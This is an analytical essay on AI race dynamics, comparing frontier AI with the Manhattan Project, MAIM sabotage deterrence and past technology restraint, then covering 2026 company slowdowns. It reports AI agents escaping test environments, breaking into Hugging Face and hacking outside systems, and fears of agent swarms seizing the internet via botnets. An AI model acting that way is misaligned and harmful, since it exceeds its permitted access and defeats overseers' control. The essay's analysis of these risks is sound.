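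Writers on AI often use this episode as a standard for caution. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that after Germany's defeat Oppenheimer asked Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, how much risk was acceptable, and that Compton set a limit of three in a million. But the alarm dates from 1942, while Germany was still fighting, and the figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 after talking to Compton. Bethe later denied that there had been any such probability to weigh. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes a different remark by Compton from Buck's article, that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Compton would have had no reason to make that comparison if Germany had already lost.

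The episode shows that scientists in a race can stop to check seriously for a catastrophe. But they checked their own work in secret, and nobody else whose life was at stake had a say. They could also compare the energy gained with the energy lost and set a limit on what any explosion could do. AI developers have no equation that sets such a limit on the behaviour of a future model, and METR found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

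Even with good physics, bomb designers could make wrong predictions. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would add almost nothing to the explosion.

### The two projects compared

| | Manhattan Project | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
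| Purpose | A weapon, at first to counter a German one | Products and research tools, and for some companies superintelligence |
| End point | A bomb that explodes | None that everyone agrees on |
| Secrecy | Hidden from the public and most of Congress | Public products, but many secret methods |
| Ownership | Government | Private companies |
| Cost | About $2 billion in total | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year |
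| Spread of knowledge | Mainly spies and, later, official publications | Research papers, copied outputs, staff moves and open-weight models |
| Civilian value | Little from the bomb, more from reactors and isotopes | Large and immediate |
| Can the product escape? | No | Possibly |

AI development costs much more than the Manhattan Project did, even relative to the economy. Hendrycks and colleagues put the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP. Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. That is roughly 2% of GDP, although some of it pays for ordinary cloud computing and for data centres abroad. A shortage of private money could hardly justify a government project, which would have to offer something else, such as better security or control over the companies.

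AI is harder to stop than the Manhattan Project was because private companies own it and civilians use it. The American government could have closed Los Alamos without taking a useful product away from anyone. Closing the AI companies would upset their customers and shareholders. But companies that sell to the public have to obey courts and regulators, whereas the Manhattan Project was so secret that Harry Truman did not learn its details until he became president.

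Winning is harder to define for AI than it was for the Manhattan Project because AI development has no end point. The Americans knew in July 1945 that they had a working bomb. AI developers release a better model every few months, so a government that funded a race to AGI might not be able to tell when it had won, unless a burst of recursive self-improvement put it far ahead.

Knowledge also spreads more easily in AI. Fuchs could pass the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, but the Soviets still had to find uranium and build their own reactors. Someone who steals a trained AI model has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Many Chinese developers give their models away.

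The analogy works best for scarce materials. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium because both are physical goods that governments can count and track, and few countries can produce the most advanced chips or enrich uranium. But a uranium bomb still requires enriched uranium, while better algorithms can reduce the number of chips needed for a given level of AI.

The Manhattan Project analogy is weakest on loss of control. A bomb can explode by accident, but it cannot copy itself or resist being dismantled. The builder of a bomb mainly has to fear someone else having one, while the builder of a superintelligence might also have to fear the machine itself, so coming first could offer no protection.

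### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that a crash project to build superintelligence would defeat itself. For the sake of argument, they accept its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their survival.

On those assumptions, a Chinese government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to attack the American project before it was complete. It might use cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres, hoping to avoid a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see three ways America could escape this danger, and find a problem with each:

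- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and America would have no race to win.
- America might hide the project. But the construction, the electricity use and the movements of researchers would be hard to conceal.
- China might expect to win. But then the race would be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety.

Better security would not solve the problem, because China would keep up if it could still steal the research and might see an attack as its only option if it could not.

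Even without a war, America could lose control of the AI it built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is in general, but argue that a decisive advantage makes it more likely. Such an advantage probably requires AI to improve very rapidly, because other countries could keep up with gradual progress. Rapid improvement would leave safety researchers the least time to adapt their methods to each new system. Success could also endanger American democracy, because whoever controlled a system able to defeat foreign armies could use it against other Americans. A hurried, secret project would leave the public little chance to prevent that.

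They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better when

10p > 2p + 1(1 − p), or p > 1/9

A country would need to be only about 11% sure of its rival, so even quite poor verification might be enough.

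That result depends heavily on the numbers, which Katzke and Futerman chose only as an illustration. In the earlier example with a 15% risk from each racer, a state had to be 63% sure. Roussel and colleagues' model produces a trust dilemma in only one of its four worlds. Katzke and Futerman also give a case where racing makes sense. If America thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but holding back carries a 20% risk of an equally bad Chinese project, a government concerned with survival will build it.

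Their reply about an unaware China is also hasty, because the Chinese government could become aware later. If American officials expected China to start racing in five years, they might try to finish before then. But an enormous American project would likely alert China sooner.

An attack is also less certain than their argument suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. America did neither. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a country would attack a nuclear power's AI project, but they think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way.

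The argument works best against people who make the strongest claims for winning the race. Someone who wants America to lead in AI for ordinary economic or military reasons can accept all of it. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose an AI Manhattan Project. They picture a compound in the American desert that satellites would easily spot, and expect rivals to disable it before it could succeed. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power avoids attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

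A government would begin by spying on a rival's AI developers. It could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the developer might not recognise the sabotage. If that failed, the government could openly use cyberattacks against cooling systems or power plants, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the last steps would probably be unnecessary. They doubt that developers could protect themselves by moving underground, because construction could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

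Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this kind of deterrence can begin without a treaty, but they want governments to make it safer. They propose that rivals know in advance what would provoke each kind of attack. They also want companies to build large data centres far from cities, and governments to agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots. They see the standoff as temporary and expect it to give governments time and a reason to develop verification.

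If they are right, slowing down is less dangerous than the race argument implies. China could not quietly win while America paused, because America could sabotage the Chinese project too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that deterrence, unlike a race, would slow both countries down.

Such sabotage happened in the Second World War. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos destroyed equipment at the Vemork plant in Norway, which made heavy water for German reactor research. The Germans repaired it within months. American aircraft bombed the plant that November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water, killing 14 Norwegian civilians. Sabotage worked, but it took several attempts and increasing violence. Germany had already given up on building a bomb during the war. The attackers also did not risk starting a war, because the two sides were already fighting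 one.

Nuclear deterrence is simpler than MAIM because a government threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss. Under MAIM, it has to act before the danger appears, on uncertain evidence about what a rival's engineers are doing. The same chips can train a dangerous model or serve ordinary customers. An AI might also improve itself too fast for spies to notice, and copies of the model might survive elsewhere after saboteurs destroyed a data centre.

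Defences could improve as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI-assisted monitoring might make secret sabotage impossible and large state-backed projects resistant to cyberattack. Governments would then have only missiles to threaten with, a situation the two writers consider dangerously unstable.

Governments could also blame each other for attacks that neither ordered. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without the company's knowledge. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese laboratory during a crisis, the Chinese government might reasonably mistake the break-in for the start of a US government campaign.

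Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that MAIM already described the relationship between the AI superpowers. But the threat of sabotage has not visibly deterred American companies, which have since kept building larger data centres and better models. Nobody has publicly shown that a foreign government disabled one of their training runs. Sabotage may have happened in secret, or other governments may not see these companies as making a bid for world domination.

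Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium as ineffective because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance. But MAIM's threat of sabotage is also unreliable if a country can't see what its rival is doing. If America could watch a Chinese project closely enough to know when to sabotage it, it could probably also tell whether China was breaking a treaty. However, spies can act on evidence they never reveal, while a government that accuses another of cheating may have to show its proof.

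## Have states and scientists held back powerful technologies before?

The United States kept building its atomic bomb after Germany had given up on one. Many accelerationists see this as an example of a general rule that someone will always build a technology if it is valuable enough. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley. They point out that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, for example, an American and a Frenchman independently discovered the modern method of smelting aluminium. They also list controls that failed, such as American limits on strong encryption in the 1990s. They conclude that nobody can prevent a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages.

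Barnett and his co-authors make a claim about giving up a technology for good. They accept that people may be able to delay or regulate one, and pacing or a pause requires only a delay. Simultaneous inventions show that one inventor holding back makes little difference, but they don't show what happens if all the likely inventors hold back. A rebuttal from the Cosmos Institute calls Barnett and his co-authors' belief "more akin to faith than law".

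### Lists of abandoned technologies

In her 2022 essay, Grace listed valuable technologies that people had held back because of worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. Grace also noted that people can be slow to develop a technology that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

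Grace's research group, AI Impacts, studied three cases in more depth: geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. But most of the value in these cases would have gone to the public, so it is unclear how much any company or government gave up. AI companies expect to sell what they build, which gives them a stronger reason to continue.

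Lists like these may be too short. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people forget the weapons that nobody built, such as a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He also notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of restraint, though he says many need much more study.

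The lists may also be too long, because some of the technologies on them were unprofitable or did not work well. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Maas blames the decline of early electric cars on the masculine image of petrol engines, but the electric cars also had poor batteries. Such cases are weak evidence that people can hold back a technology that is useful and profitable. Secret violations can also make a ban look successful for years.

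### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1973 biologists found an easy way to combine DNA from different species. Some worried that they might accidentally create gut bacteria that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments until an international conference could assess the risks. The committee could not punish anyone, and many scientists objected, but historians report that everyone complied.

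The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California, and recommended resuming most of the work under safety rules. The pause had lasted seven months. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in 1976. The NIH funded the vast majority of such research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. Companies followed the guidelines too, although they did not have to.

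Several things made the pause easier to keep. Grace (2015) mentions in *The Asilomar Conference* that the field was small, prominent scientists led the effort, and many feared that politicians would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. On the last night, a law professor frightened the participants by explaining that they could be legally liable if anyone was harmed. The scientists also had no products to sell yet. Even so, they tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not, and AI developers may judge their own models the same way.

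The danger from recombinant DNA turned out to be tiny or non-existent. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. The episode shows that scientists can pause on weak evidence, but not that they would have stopped for good if the danger had been real. Berg doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes, which involved more money and deeper ethical conflict.

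Accounts differ on why the rules were later relaxed. *Scientific slop*, a paper on AI and genomics, attributes the change to competitive pressure, while the National Library of Medicine says experience had shown that the dangers were minimal. Both may have mattered, but the safety record since then supports the library's explanation.

### The secret Soviet weapons programme

In November 1969 President Nixon ended America's programme to develop biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Britain then proposed a treaty to ban such weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes how American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site inspections from the British draft. The two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. A few months earlier, Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their own programme,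 which grew to 40–50 facilities. Some of these could start producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned much more about the Soviet biological weapons programme in October 1989, when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. American and British officials raised the programme up to fifteen times in 1990 and 1991, but Mikhail Gorbachev kept denying that it existed. Russia admitted in 1992 that it had. Talks about access to Russia's military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

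This is the best historical evidence for the fear that a rival would cheat. One side stopped while the other only pretended to stop and sped up. In the early 1980s, observers might still have considered the treaty a success.

But America lost little by stopping. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet delivery systems could not reach any American state except Alaska. The damage could be much greater if a rival cheated on a ban and gained a decisive lead in AI.

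The Biological Weapons Convention may still have done some good. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that the treaty has 188 member states and that no state is documented to have attacked another with a biological agent since the treaty took effect in 1975. But the weapons' unreliability and the risk of retaliation may explain the lack of documented attacks as well as the treaty does.

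The Biological Weapons Convention still has no verification system. Its members put the subject back on their agenda in 2022, after what an Italian diplomat quoted by CBW Events called a 21-year deadlock. A working group is due to finish its recommendations at a session from December 7 to 11, 2026, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*.

### Nuclear tests and missiles

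Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the real test of restraint because they have no substitute. They say many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and only nine do today.

The nuclear powers also accepted limits on testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing informally in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout would expose anyone who broke the ban, and the public already feared fallout. The treaty left out underground tests, partly because the three countries could not agree on how many inspections to allow. They have kept to the ban for more than 60 years. France and China did not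 sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

In 1972 the Americans and the Soviets agreed to limit missile launchers and missile defences. Each side used satellites to check on the other. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the agreement on defences, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. But the 1972 deal did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, so both sides added more. A 1987 treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles and included on-site inspections.

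Agreements between hostile governments can therefore last for decades, even when the weapons are extremely valuable, but they can also end. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the 1987 treaty in 2019, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026. Both countries already had the weapons when they made these agreements, whereas an agreement to prevent superintelligence would have to work before anyone built it.

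### Cloning and gene-edited babies

In 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned human cloning, and nobody has given credible evidence of a cloned baby. Barnett and colleagues accept that this looks like a counterexample to their claim, but argue that cloning would take decades to give a country a competitive advantage and has been possible for only about one generation. Cloning also often fails in animals, so fear of producing sick children may be enough to explain the restraint.

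Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use it to create babies until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was broad public agreement. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited DNA was born later. Chinese investigators said he had forged ethical approval. Several American scientists had known something of his plans but had not warned the public. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

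The informal ban on creating gene-edited babies failed to stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, but he did not start a race. By 2025 no other scientist had announced the birth of a gene-edited baby, though the American start-up Preventive raised $30 million that year to research embryo editing. China also punished He instead of trying to exploit his lead. This is some evidence against the idea that China will pursue whatever other countries give up, but gene-edited babies offered it far less power than advanced AI might.

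### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required countries only to halve their use of CFCs. Governments later tightened it to a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

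The American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had long resisted regulation but came to support international limits in 1986, expecting to be able to sell substitutes. Scientists could also check compliance by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

Barnett and colleagues would attribute the success of the 1987 Montreal Protocol to good substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, but many of those substitutes were not ready when the treaty was signed. Companies had more reason to develop them once they knew the rules were coming. The treaty also began with modest limits and became stricter as the evidence improved, which is encouraging for people who favour pacing AI development.

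### The hydrogen bomb and the missile gap

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the American government's General Advisory Committee on atomic energy, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, advised against rushing to build a hydrogen bomb. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to promise not to build one either. They thought America would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the promise, and could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

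President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. By one account, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and when they said yes, he decided he had no choice. He did not ask whether the Russians might agree to stop, or how much it would matter if they finished first. The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955.

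The physicist Herbert York argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that America could safely have waited to develop the hydrogen bomb, because it could have caught up soon after any Soviet test. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, believed that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on. Both may have been right, in which case restraint would not have stopped the Soviets but would have done America little harm.

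The United States later raced to overcome a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories produced missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

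By September 1961, satellite photographs had brought the American estimate of Soviet launchers down to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably about four. Although America was well ahead, the Kennedy administration went on to plan a force of about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly because he was so far behind, and the Soviet Union later built up a huge force. Better intelligence corrected the American estimate but did not stop the race. Predictions that China will race to superintelligence also rely partly on what China could do and on what its company leaders say.

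### How does frontier AI compare?

The table gives a rough rating of these attempts on five conditions that can make restraint easier.

| Case | Low military or commercial value? | Visible violations? | Few actors? | Substitutes? | Shared fear? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | Yes, at the time | Partly | Yes | Few | Yes | Held for seven months |
| Biological weapons | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Soviet Union cheated |
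| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | No | Yes | Yes | Underground tests | Yes | Signatories complied |
| US–Soviet missile limits | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Lasted decades, then ended |
| Gene-edited babies | Yes, so far | Partly | No | Embryo screening | Yes | One known violator |
| CFCs | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, eventually | Yes | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Hydrogen bomb | No | Yes, if tested | Yes | Partly | No | Both countries built it |
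| Frontier AI in 2026 | No | Disputed | At the frontier | Disputed | Growing | Undecided |

Seven cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. Still, they suggest that governments can restrain even a valuable technology if they can detect violations, and that restraint can fail for a technology of little value if they can't. Restraint failed for the hydrogen bomb even though few countries were involved and violations would have been visible. But the United States never offered the Soviet Union a deal, so nobody knows whether one would have worked.

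Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and judges it harder to control on most of them, though he admits that the ratings are his own judgement. He thinks the main barrier to control is that the same AI has both military and economic uses, so restricting one would also restrict the other. But a slowdown would give up less of AI's value than a permanent ban, and a system that its makers could not control might be worth very little to them.

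Sources disagree about how easily outsiders could detect violations. AI developers can hide software and copy models instantly, but Dasdan acknowledges that large training runs need specialised chips and data centres that outsiders can partly observe. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. A limit on the total size of data centres would therefore be easier to check than a rule on what people do inside them.

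Few companies can build the most capable models, which makes a slowdown at the frontier easier to organise. Many more can run or modify open-weight models, so an agreement that covered existing capabilities as well as new frontier models would involve more actors.

Barnett and colleagues think nothing can substitute for AI that does whole jobs by itself, because tools that help people will always be less productive. Supporters of a slowdown can answer that existing models and specialised tools could provide many of the benefits in the meantime. Those models and tools would not provide all the benefits, however, or satisfy a government that wanted a decisive advantage.

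Fear of AI is growing among researchers and the public, but nobody can measure the risk of losing control of a future AI the way scientists could measure fallout and the ozone hole. The recombinant DNA pause, which took about a year to organise, shows that people sometimes act before they have such measurements. Treaties can take far longer. Governments agreed on a comprehensive ban on chemical weapons only in 1993, 78 years after armies first used them on a large scale. Dasdan conjectures that less time than that will pass between the first credible evidence of dangerous AI capabilities and their deployment.

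## What happened when AI companies tried to slow down in 2026?

Most past attempts at restraint came from governments and university scientists, but in 2026 some came from the frontier AI companies. If the race argument is right, a company that slows down alone will lose its place to rivals that carry on, so none will do it for long, though many may say they would gladly slow down together.

### From a dropped promise to a call to slow down

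Anthropic acted on that prediction early in the year. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself in 2023, had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. In February 2026 the company adopted a new version without the promise to pause alone. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A leader can lose some time and still be ahead, so the company kept its promise for the situation in which a delay would least harm its competitive position.

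In June, Anthropic asked for the option to slow down, but not for a slowdown itself. In their July 28 letter, the employees also asked only for the tools to pace AI development, not yet for anyone to use them. Amodei went further on September 12, when he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models.

Amodei gave two reasons. AI's growing part in building its own successors had made progress drastically faster, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better behaved swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Both reasons concern the danger of AI rather than his objection in January, which was that rivals were unwilling to stop. In terms of the race argument, he had raised his estimate of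 how much risk a slowdown would remove, and he still wanted a coordinated plan in which nobody would lose a commercial advantage.

Amodei also explained why he had seen little point in the pause demanded by the 2023 open letter. He argued that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he said, misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but the letter also called for using the pause to develop shared safety rules and outside audits, and that work could have started without more capable models. Amodei's own plan, three years later, began with letting in outside evaluators.

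### Who agreed and who refused

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed within hours, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused.

Meta's refusal matters because it builds models near the frontier, so a voluntary pact without it would leave the other companies with a rival to fear. Nvidia's matters because it sells chips to nearly all of these companies and earns more when they build faster. Huang has said publicly that safety doesn't require sacrificing speed. "Trust and innovation are not in conflict," he said at the White House on September 29, as Basu reported.

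Huang signed the accord on AI safety, as did Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Companies that disagreed about slowing down could all accept the one-page text because it did not require them to. Amodei called it only "a start".

### The charge of self-interest

Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. The company had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public, amid talk of a $30 trillion market. A limit on the whole industry could help a leader stay ahead.

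Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to the industry policing itself. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, had made a more hostile version of the charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators. Karpf's criticism implies that the government should set the pace of AI development, whereas Sacks's implies that it should ignore calls to slow down.

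The law that Amodei outlined in November does not fit the usual pattern of regulatory capture, in which big companies can afford to follow the rules and small ones cannot. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so start-ups would be exempt. Testers from the government or licensed third parties could block Anthropic's releases and even its internal training. Obeying the law also would not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies should still be held responsible for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care.

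But a rule for frontier companies alone could protect the leader among them, and investors did not seem to expect much of a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced that the company would delay its next model. How much the companies gave up is a better test of motive than one morning's trading, which is weak evidence because buyers may have liked something else in the announcement or thought that a safer company would last longer.

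### What the companies held back

Companies build a model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict an enormous body of text, and in reinforcement learning it gets rewards for good results on tasks such as writing code. OpenAI and Anthropic held back different parts of this work.

| When | Company | What it held back | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, for two weeks | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Other training |
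| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its newest models | ChatGPT, the public API and product launches |
| November to January, at least | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Work on and with existing models |
| First 14 days of each new frontier model | Anthropic | Use of that model in research on more capable ones | Its use in safety and security work |
| Announced November 30, until filters against misuse improve | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Internal use |

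OpenAI acted both times because a model had got out of its test environment. The September halt ended with lasting changes. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's business hardly paused, though. On September 29, with the halt still on, the company presented new products at its developer conference, including a personal assistant. During Altman's speech there, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. The halt therefore shows that OpenAI would stop after an embarrassing failure, but not whether it would stop in response to a warning.

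Anthropic's delay is more interesting as a test because no incident forced it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Amodei wanted time to better protect the model's weights and align the model more reliably. The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to safety work, in addition to dozens who had already moved. A six-week delay matters in this market because, as Amodei notes, American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

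The halt on releases is a weaker kind of restraint. It protects the public from misuse, but Anthropic can keep using the unreleased models, so its own research doesn't have to slow. Outsiders may also know less about its progress.

### Is a fortnight long enough?

The 14-day wait has attracted the most scorn. It is a small version of a law Amodei wants, under which companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. A regulator could extend that period substantially. The wait is meant to keep people involved in each round of improvement, so that AI never builds successors that no one understands.

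In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises his earlier comparison of AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading the November essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the point where nobody could stop the AI. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days.

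The same calculation gives a better result for the legal proposal. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain. Both totals are upper limits, because researchers could keep using the previous model to improve the next one during each wait. They would lose only the extra help that the newest model could have given. The number of model generations is also a guess.

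Häggström's deeper complaint is that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait by itself. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do. He belongs to a camp called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Mowshowitz and Buterin defended it in reply.

Amodei has a different way of influencing rivals, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, it is too simple to assume that rivals will not follow, because companies compete for staff as well as customers. But the method works best for the leading company, so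 Anthropic has to keep racing to set the example. Mowshowitz objects that this draws other companies into both races, and that Anthropic could set a good example from second place.

In the November essay, Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe AI could not be built safely. This partly replaces the promise the company dropped in February, but nobody outside can hold Anthropic to it, since it depends on what Anthropic itself comes to believe.

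### Letting outsiders in

Anthropic agreed at once to admit the outside evaluators, whom Amodei modelled on the supervisors who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will bring in several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The first had begun work by November.

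This step would make the others believable. A company might slow down if its rivals did, but it cannot check for itself whether they have. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October gave an early indication of what such an evaluator can make public. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could say that Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on it. A rival reading the report would learn METR's conclusions and how far to trust them, but would see only a minority of the best evidence.

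The cuts point to a problem for pacing. An evaluator can't show that a company is going slowly without describing how its research works, and competitors can learn from the description. Companies would instead have to accept the word of an evaluator they all trust. METR is a plausible candidate, but much of what it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain about them.

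### Perplexity as a speed limit

Companies that wanted to keep to a common limit would also need a common scale. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

During pretraining, the model sees a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. If it gave the token that really came next a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The loss is zero when the model was certain and right, and it grows as the prediction gets worse. The average over a text of *N* tokens is the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss:

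L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

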